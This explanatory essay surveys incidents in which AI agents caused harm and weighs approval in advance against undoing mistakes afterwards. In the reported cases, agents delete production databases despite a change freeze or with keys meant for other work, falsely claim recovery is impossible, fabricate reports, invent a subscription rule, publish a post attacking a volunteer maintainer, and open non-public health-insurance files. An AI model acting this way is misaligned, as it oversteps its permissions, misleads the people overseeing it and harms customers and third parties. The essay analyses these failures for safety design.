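PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a version of the system for testing changes. It tried to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It used a digital key from an unrelated file. Crane had created the key for managing web addresses and didn't know it could also delete storage. The deletion took one request and nine seconds.

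The backups Crane knew about were stored in the same volume, and the newest usable copy was three months old. Restoring it let his customers work again, but without the bookings or accounts from those three months.

The next day was a Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. If a company took 20 bookings a day, on average 10 days ahead, it would have about 200 outstanding at any time, and rebuilding them all at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours.

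Restoring the old copy also left PocketOS with records that didn't match those of Stripe, which handles its payments. Customers who had signed up in the previous three months no longer had accounts at PocketOS, but Stripe was still charging them. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything newer. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered newer data, in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". Railway keeps separate copies at another site for disasters such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that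 the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

The recovery may have been slightly incomplete. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* describes what Railway recovered as a more recent backup, which could lack the last changes before the deletion. The rental companies had also been working in the old copy all weekend, so PocketOS would have had to merge their new entries into the recovered data. Replacing the old copy with the recovered data would have erased the weekend's bookings, much as restoring the seat count erased another customer's sale.

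Recovering the data did not undo the disruption on Saturday. Much of it fell on the rental companies and the people at their counters, who had chosen neither Cursor nor Railway. Crane accepted some of the blame, telling a critic that PocketOS's mistake was "having a production key on our computer". He also said he had stayed up for two days straight to help his customers.

### A 48-hour delay

Railway already had a way to prevent most of this harm, but it didn't cover deletions requested directly by software, as the agent's was. Those took effect at once, while anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to software requests and also delays the deletion of backups.

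Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes of the deletion, so if the 48-hour delay had been in place, he could probably have restored everything before any rental company opened on Saturday. The delay works well for a live database because people quickly notice when one disappears, but it would probably run out before anyone checked an archive that is opened once a year.

Crane also argued that a destructive request should need a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, for example by text message or email, and that each key should work only for particular jobs. A confirmation would also protect the archive, but unlike the delay, it would interrupt someone for every deletion, including harmless ones.

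Other Railway customers can't count on the same recovery. In *Database Recovery*, persone950 asked for help after mistakenly deleting a live database that had no backup. Railway's automated reply was "We don't recover data lost to user-initiated actions." Another customer, docrocket-mad, got a similar answer in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and objected that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data. The new delay wouldn't help in docrocket-mad's case, because the customer deleted the database's contents but not its storage volume. A developer deciding how much freedom to give an agent should therefore rely on the recovery terms that apply to every customer and treat the PocketOS recovery as good luck.

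### Replit and the rollback that supposedly didn't exist

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose product lets people create software by describing it. After nine days, SaaStr reports, the agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order in capital letters eleven times. He hadn't realised that the app's development and live versions shared one database.

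The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Replit had been saving checkpoints, and Lemkin recovered the data himself, as Fortune (2025) reports. According to The Stack, Replit's introductory documentation already explained how to return an app, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint.

Wrongly reporting that recovery is impossible can be just as harmful as reporting a cancellation that never happened, because someone who believes the report may stop trying to recover. Vanlightly, an engineer who has written about repairing agents' mistakes, considers it lucky that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway.

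The PocketOS agent also called its deletion irreversible. PocketOS couldn't reverse it with the tools it had, but Railway had access to another copy. In both cases the sensible response was to contact the hosting company before giving up, and preferably to keep the agent away from the system in the meantime. Abdelwahab warns that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse by trying to fix it, though he gives no figures.

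In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said that the agent had hallucinated the claim and that the company now makes sure it searches Replit's documentation. This should help when the documentation is complete. It wouldn't have been enough at Railway, because the documentation Crane quotes contained a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent that read this would have reached the same wrong conclusion.

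Replit's rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including useful edits and the conversation with the agent. It also can't restore confidence in the agent's reports. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said that the agent had fabricated reports and user data, so he had reason to check its other work even after the deleted records were recovered.

Lemkin, who had chosen the tool, bore most of the harm, and The Stack doubts that much was at stake in what it calls a "pet project". Lemkin doesn't seem to have reacted as the players in the trust game did to a partner who lied. He told Fortune that AI systems "lie" as much by design as by fault, and that he would challenge such a claim next time. This is only one person's reaction, and he was already enthusiastic about these tools.

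Replit also began giving each app separate databases for development and live use. By default, its agent can now reach only the development database, which prevents this kind of deletion rather than undoing it.

Restoring from a copy doesn't always work this well. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed a developer's database. The backups restored only part of the data.

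### A support bot's invented rule

Deleted data can be restored exactly, but people may act on a false statement before it is corrected. In April 2025, some Cursor users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them asked customer support, and an AI system that signed its email "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such rule. The user posted the answer on Reddit, where others said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

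Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied on Reddit that customers were free to use several machines. On the forum Hacker News, he apologised, blamed the logouts on a software fault and said the company had refunded the user. He also said Cursor would label AI-written support emails from then on.

The refund fully compensated for one subscription but did nothing for customers who had cancelled because of a rule that didn't exist, or who had read the complaint but not the reply. If 100 people cancelled who would otherwise have paid 20 dollars a month for another year, Cursor would have lost 24,000 dollars in sales, far more than the refund cost. Some may have come back after reading Truell's reply. Cursor bore this loss itself, so it had a good reason to correct the mistake quickly and publicly.

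The email went out as intended, so no software error would have triggered a correction. Customers checked the answer, which they could do only because one of them made it public. If customers kept the answers to themselves, a bot could go on giving wrong ones for much longer. Cursor could also use gating, by having a person review any reply that states a rule missing from the company's written policies. Most replies would still go out immediately.

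### A blog post about a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted a human to be responsible for contributions. The agent then published a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice and of guarding his territory.

The agent later published an apology conceding that it had crossed a line, which corrected the record for people who read both posts. But Shambaugh estimated on his blog that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its original post. Deleting that post would have stopped new readers from finding it there, but others had already quoted it, including Shambaugh in his response.

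The dispute then led to another false publication when the technology magazine Ars Technica covered it in an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. An AI tool had made them up, and the magazine retracted the article and apologised. The agent's own apology couldn't have fixed this, because the mistake was someone else's. As with the supplier who buys timber for a withdrawn order, the agent's log would not record what happened.

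Shambaugh had far fewer remedies than Cursor's customers. They could complain to a company with a reputation to protect, while the person running the agent in his case was anonymous. He also had no subscription to refund. An apology written by software takes its operator almost no effort, and studies of apologies and trust suggest that such apologies do little to restore trust.

Holding the post back would have done little harm, because it wasn't urgent. An operator could let an agent write freely about code and require approval for anything that criticises a named person. But the operator would have to read such posts carefully, and one who doesn't mind what their agent publishes might approve them anyway.

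### Files that an agent has already opened

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Opening a file leaves its contents unchanged, so there is nothing to restore from a backup. It does change who has access to the information, and no later action can reverse that.

Software designed around compensation could easily miss this kind of disclosure. A tool that opens files would normally count as read-only, and RAC treats a tool without a compensating action as having no side effects. Either standard would class reading a confidential file as harmless.

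After a disclosure, the agent's operator can delete its copies, and the owner of the files can block access. This limits further spread, but it's hard to prove that no copy remains. The log that a saga needs for undoing other steps may also contain the file's text, so the operator may have to choose between keeping a full record of what the agent did and removing the information it shouldn't have seen. The operator could keep the file's name and the time of access in the log and delete the contents.

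How much harm remains after an agent reads a non-public file depends on what the file contains. The owner of an exposed password can make it useless by changing it, but a patient has no similar remedy for an exposed diagnosis. Non-public files don't necessarily contain patient information, but an agent can't always tell before opening them. Protection therefore has to come before the agent opens a file, either by limiting which files it may open or by requiring a person's permission.

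### The cases side by side

| Case | Remedy | What came back | What remained | Who bore most of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS database | Old backup and manual rebuilding, then Railway's newer copy | All or nearly all of the data | A disrupted weekend and days of extra work | Rental companies, their customers and PocketOS |
| Replit database | Rollback to a checkpoint | The deleted records | Lost time and doubts about the agent's other work | Lemkin |
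| Cursor's invented rule | Correction, apology and refund | One user's money and the correct policy | Cancellations, and readers who missed the correction | Cursor and its customers |
| Post about Shambaugh | Apology from the agent | An admission that the post went too far | Readers who believed the post, and copies of it | Shambaugh |
| Medicare files | None that reverses it; deleting copies limits the spread | Nothing | Exposure of the contents | Whoever the files concern |

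### What case reports leave out

Much of the evidence on these cases comes from people with an interest in how others see them. Crane was angry with Railway and had contacted lawyers when he wrote his account. Abdelwahab's post defends Railway and recommends its own tools for agents. Their accounts are most convincing where they agree, as they do on the recovery and on how easily the agent could delete the volume.

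The agents' own explanations, which news reports often quote because they are entertaining, are weaker evidence. Crane's agent listed the safety rules it had broken, and Lemkin's wrote that it had "panicked". A language model produces such text when asked to explain itself, but the text may have little to do with what caused the action.

Many reports also appear before anyone knows how the recovery will end. Crane published his account while his data was still missing. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public list of incidents, records "significant data loss". AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* uses the same phrase about the Replit case, although Lemkin recovered his records. Counting permanent losses from these entries would therefore give too high a total. Later articles can also contain errors. Mallett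 (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports the PocketOS recovery but wrongly describes Cursor as an Anthropic product.

Counting only the final result would be misleading in the other direction. It would class PocketOS as a complete success and leave out the people who turned up on Saturday for cars that nobody could find.

The cases that become public are also unusual. Suppose agents delete 1,000 databases by mistake and people restore 990 of them. If journalists cover half of the permanent losses but only one in 500 of the recoveries, they will report five losses and about two recoveries. A reader would conclude that undoing usually fails, even though it worked 99% of the time. The bias could run the other way if companies keep their permanent losses quiet.

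Routine reversals rarely make the news. IT Brew describes an agent at a cleaning company that updates records of finished jobs. The agent could overwrite a correct record, which might affect what people are paid. CJ Combs, a consultant who worked on it, added a second agent that keeps new records in a temporary store, where an employee can undo a mistake. IT Brew gives no figure for how often this happens.

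Hosting companies could supply better numbers from their own systems. Railway could count how many deletions its customers reverse within 48 hours and how many customers ask for help after that deadline, and Replit could do the same for its rollbacks. If they recorded which requests came from agents, the figures would also show whether people catch an agent's mistakes as quickly as their own.

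## When compensation can replace approval in advance

An agent can reasonably act first and undo later if its mistakes are easy to reverse and somebody will notice them in time. If either condition fails, the agent should usually ask for approval first. Few agent actions seem to be completely irreversible, but people may not be prepared to reverse the rest.

### How many actions can't be undone

The largest estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and had the Claude model classify each one from the surrounding text. Claude judged 0.8% of them, about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person could approve every irreversible action and leave more than 99% of the agents' actions uninterrupted.

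The share of tasks that include an irreversible step must be higher. If an agent makes 50 calls per task and irreversible calls are spread randomly, about a third of tasks will contain at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so the true share is likely lower.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The sample also includes calls that only look something up. If those made up three quarters of the total, 3.2% of the calls that changed something would be irreversible. An agent that books trips would presumably have a higher share of irreversible calls than one that edits code.

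The classification is rough, too. Claude could see a hotel booking but not necessarily whether it was refundable. Anthropic couldn't distinguish real actions from tests. Its researchers also couldn't read the underlying data because of privacy restrictions, though they checked the method against internal data where they could.

A reversible action can be undone only if somebody has built a way to undo it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works, mostly recent research on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27, or 6%, included any kind of rollback. Some of those restore only the agent's own memory, and fewer can reverse an external effect such as a payment. None reports how often recovery works or what it costs.

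Ding and colleagues don't present this as a complete count, and the systems described in research papers may differ from commercial products. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so missed papers probably don't explain the low count.

### When it pays to ask

Whether to ask for approval depends on what it costs and how much harm it prevents. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and K the average cost of a wrong action that goes ahead. Without approval, mistakes cost p × K per action. If asking costs a per action and catches a share g of the mistakes, the total becomes a + p × (1 − g) × K. Asking is therefore cheaper when

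a < p × g × K

K depends on what happens after the mistake. With probability d, someone notices in time to compensate, which costs c and leaves a residue worth r. Otherwise the full loss, L, remains:

K = d(c + r) + (1 − d)L

These figures are invented. Reading a request takes one minute of a person's time at 30 euros an hour, so *a* is 0.50 euros. The agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, the person catches 60% of those, and a mistake that nobody repairs costs 300 euros.

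| | Refundable booking | Email to a client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes noticed in time (d) | 95% | 90% |
| Cost of compensating (c) | 5 euros | 5 euros |
| Residue (r) | 2 euros | 200 euros |
| Average cost of a mistake (K) | 21.65 euros | 214.50 euros |
| Harm that asking prevents, per action | 0.26 euros | 2.57 euros |
| Cost of asking, per action | 0.50 euros | 0.50 euros |
| Better choice | Let it run | Ask first |

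Most of the cost of a wrong booking, 15 of the 21.65 euros, comes from the few that nobody notices in time. Asking about every booking would be cheaper if travellers noticed fewer than about 88% of wrong bookings before the cancellation deadline. A reminder of the dates, sent a week before the deadline, might therefore be as useful as an approval prompt, and it wouldn't delay the booking.

A reminder wouldn't help much with the email. Even if the sender noticed every mistake, asking first would still prevent 2.46 euros of harm per email, because the residue is so large. That residue depends on who receives the message, and studies with people suggest that an apology alone repairs little. The agent could email a colleague without asking, since a mistake there might leave only 5 euros' worth of confusion.

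With these figures, asking is worthwhile whenever an average mistake costs more than about 42 euros. Booking a non-refundable 300-euro room by mistake costs well over that. For actions such as deleting a live database, asking is worthwhile even if mistakes are very rare. If one deletion in 10,000 is wrong and costs a million euros, asking prevents an average of 60 euros of harm per deletion.

Engineers already make choices like these without a formula. CJ Combs, a consultant, gave a cleaning company's staff a way to undo an agent's changes to their records. IT Brew reports that he also added a confirmation step to an agent that schedules sales meetings, because it might invite the wrong person. The company can quietly correct its own records, but it can't withdraw an invitation once a customer has read it.

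### Approvals that people stop reading

The formula treats g, the share of mistakes that approval catches, as fixed, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. If that reduced g from 60% to 10%, asking about the client email would prevent only 0.43 euros of harm, less than the 0.50 euros it costs to ask. Asking about refundable bookings could therefore make it not worth asking about emails. Letting an agent make the bookings without approval, and undoing the wrong ones, keeps requests rare enough that people still read them.

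People seem to rely less on approval as they get used to agents. Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks before each action. New users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

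Anthropic's researchers conclude that experienced users move from approving individual actions to watching and stepping in, and they advise against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The figures also have other possible explanations. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and some may just have changed a default setting they disliked. Programming also suits this approach because programmers can test code before releasing it, whereas an email to a client can't be stopped once the agent has sent it.

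An agent could also ask only when it is unsure. Suppose it flags a tenth of its refundable bookings as doubtful, and 12% of those are wrong, compared with 0.9% of the rest. Asking about a flagged booking then prevents an average of 1.56 euros of harm, and asking about any other prevents 0.12. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging, though Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. An agent also won't flag a booking if it looks up the wrong conference and is confident that it has the right one.

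### The deposit and the security check

Stopping an agent can also cost the user money. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, describe a user who asks an agent to secure a rental apartment. The agent is allowed to pay a holding deposit, which the user forfeits if the application isn't completed, and to send only the documents the application requires. After it pays the deposit, the letting agency's own agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification.

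A security monitor detects that this exceeds the permission and stops everything. The user's data is safe, but the deposit is lost, the application is incomplete, and the user sees only an error message. Someone applying in person could have argued with the agency or handed over the data to save the deposit. No compensating action can recover the money, so Bhatia and Neuman want the system to explain the choice to the user before it stops.

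Paying the deposit takes the apartment off the market, so the usual advice to leave irreversible steps until the end wouldn't work here. But the agent could ask the agency for a list of required documents before paying. If the list included a full bank history, the user could refuse without losing any money. Asking about the documents would be more useful than asking the user whether to pay the deposit, which they have already agreed to do.

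Bhatia and Neuman also want permissions to include a remedy. Agents can carry permission in a capability token, a digital pass that allows its holder to do specific things, such as spend up to a certain amount. In SagaLLM, the compensating actions are part of the plan, but the letting agency's agent has never seen the user's plan, so it wouldn't know how to undo anything it did on the user's behalf. If the token also contained the compensating action and the authority to run it, any agent that received the token could undo what it had done.

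This would also make the terms for undoing an action part of the original approval. A traveller could approve 300 euros for a hotel room, for example, provided the agent can cancel it until Friday for a 50-euro fee.

The proposal is untested and has some gaps. Services can check many tokens without contacting a central system, which is convenient but makes it hard to tell every agent holding a copy that the task has been cancelled. It is also unclear who is legally responsible when one company's agent causes a failure and another company's agent issued the remedy. Finally, a token that lets an agent request a refund doesn't force the hotel to pay it.

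Bhatia and Neuman would use reversibility as the main test of when an agent needs more certainty before acting. That is a good starting point, but the formula suggests it isn't enough. If travellers noticed only half of their wrong bookings in time, asking about a fully refundable booking would prevent 1.84 euros of harm, well above the cost of asking.

### Whether easy undo makes developers careless

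If undoing an agent's actions is cheap and reliable, developers may put less effort into preventing mistakes. Bhatia and Neuman call this a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else bears the cost. A developer who wants a fast product with few interruptions could let the agent guess more often and rely on compensating actions to correct its mistakes, leaving others to pay for the cancellations.

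The email in the table shows how this could happen without anyone being reckless. Suppose the developer's company bears only a tenth of the harm from a wrong email, and the client bears the rest. Asking for approval then prevents 0.26 euros of harm to the company and costs it 0.50 euros, so the company lets the agent send emails without asking. The calculation is correct for the company, but it leaves out the nine tenths of the harm that the client bears.

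Road safety researchers have long disputed the idea. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded to safer cars by taking more risks, so that greater danger to pedestrians partly offset the gains in drivers' safety. Gerald Wilde went further in 1982, proposing that people adjust their behaviour to keep their overall risk at a level they accept. But in a 2003 study of US seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the laws saved lives, and they found no significant evidence that the laws made people drive less carefully.

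The problem could be worse for agents than for drivers, because a driver who takes more risks may be injured, whereas a developer whose agent books the wrong week loses at most a customer. But a company can count its agent's cancellations and act on the figures, while drivers rarely learn how close they came to an accident. Bhatia and Neuman present their concern as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect in working agent systems.

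Undoing can still be worthwhile even if developers become more careless. In the invented example, a wrong booking costs 300 euros if nobody can undo it and 21.65 on average if somebody usually can. Mistakes would have to become nearly 14 times as common to cancel out that benefit. For the client email, the average cost only falls from 300 to 214.50 euros, so a 40% increase in mistakes would cancel out the benefit. Carelessness is most dangerous where compensation repairs little, particularly if developers get used to easy cancellations and then treat emails the same way.

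Bhatia and Neuman suggest that every compensating action should permanently lower the reputation score of the agent that caused the failure, much as airlines record near-misses. Recording compensating actions seems sensible, but an automatic penalty would punish an agent that cancels a trip because the rental firm has no cars, and it would give operators a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected. It would be fairer to count only cancellations that follow the agent's own errors, though somebody would have to decide which those are.

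### Undo buttons that promise too much

People may also take more risks because they think they can undo more than they can. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, warn against the "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". Their prototype, TaskVM, controls an agent that clicks and types in ordinary applications. It labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. When a user asks to roll back a task, TaskVM first shows which steps it would restore and which effects it can't compensate for automatically.

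These labels help, but they leave room for disagreement. Yang and colleagues give a mistaken notification as an example of a compensatable action, because the agent can send a cancellation message. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible. Both labels are reasonable for much the same action, but a user who sees "compensatable" may expect more than a second email. Describing the result would be clearer. In the invented trip from earlier, the button could show that cancelling returns 650 of the 700 euros, and that the agent can correct the email but not recall it.

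Accurate labels also don't guarantee that the undo will work. In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that called for it. Two simpler agents failed in all such trials, 3 for one and 5 for the other, because they had no restore command. With so few trials, TaskVM's true success rate could be much higher or lower than two thirds.

Yang and colleagues also compared TaskVM with a chat interface in a study with 37 people. Participants watched replayed tasks, so the agent's results were the same with both, but they reported more trust and more control over recovery with TaskVM. An interface can therefore raise people's confidence even when the agent performs no better. That confidence is useful if the labels are accurate, but a misleading undo button might also produce it.

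### Who decides what can be reversed

Developers can't decide by themselves whether an action is reversible, because the other party usually has to accept the cancellation. When the two sides disagree, the law or the rules of a market determine whether the cancellation stands.

Section 10 of the United States' Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", such as a hotel's automated booking system. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is one state's version of the section.

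If the system gave the person no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, they can cancel the transaction. They must report the mistake promptly, return whatever they received and not have benefited from it. The last condition excludes some purchases altogether, such as a market report bought by mistake, because the buyer can return the file but has already had access to the information.

Under the rule, approval and undoing are alternatives. According to the Act's official comments, a seller can meet the requirement with a confirmation screen that shows the order before the customer commits to it. A hotel that asks guests to confirm their dates therefore doesn't have to let them cancel under this rule, but it may have to if it doesn't ask. The hotel can't use its terms and conditions to avoid the rule.

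The outcome is less clear when the customer's own agent makes the mistake. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, consider a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They read section 10 as letting the customer reverse the purchase if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the rule similarly and adds that it applies even if the user made the error.

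The official comments, however, limit this part of the rule to human errors and leave a program's own errors to other rules, including the general law of mistake. On that reading, a traveller who types the wrong week into a hotel's booking system may be able to cancel, but one whose agent picks the wrong week can't rely on the same protection. Stern and Greenwood themselves describe the implications as "largely untested".

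The general law of mistake is harder to use. Stern and Greenwood give the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. To escape the hotel contract, the customer would have to show that the mistake concerned a basic assumption, that it materially harmed her, and that she didn't bear the risk of it. She would also have to show either that the hotel had reason to know about the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A French hotel would normally have no reason to know unless the agent had mentioned the Texas conference in the booking.

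Financial markets can be even stricter about reversing mistakes. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of those stocks, where prices had moved at least 30% from the opening price. Knight had to honour the rest and lost more than 460 million dollars.

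Knight's software wasn't an AI agent, but an agent that trades or buys on a market would face similar rules. The people who had traded with Knight had done nothing wrong, and some had probably made further trades relying on those deals. Cancelling all the trades would have passed Knight's loss on to them. Knight could still compensate by selling the shares it had bought, but only at whatever price buyers would pay.

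Noticing a mistake quickly may also not be enough. Knight's staff stopped the software within an hour, but most of the damage was already permanent. A person could not have approved each of the several million orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later faulted the firm for lacking adequate controls on the orders it sent to the market. A cap on the total value of its trades could have stopped the software after the first few minutes without anyone approving individual orders. A spending limit could do the same for an agent that books hotels.
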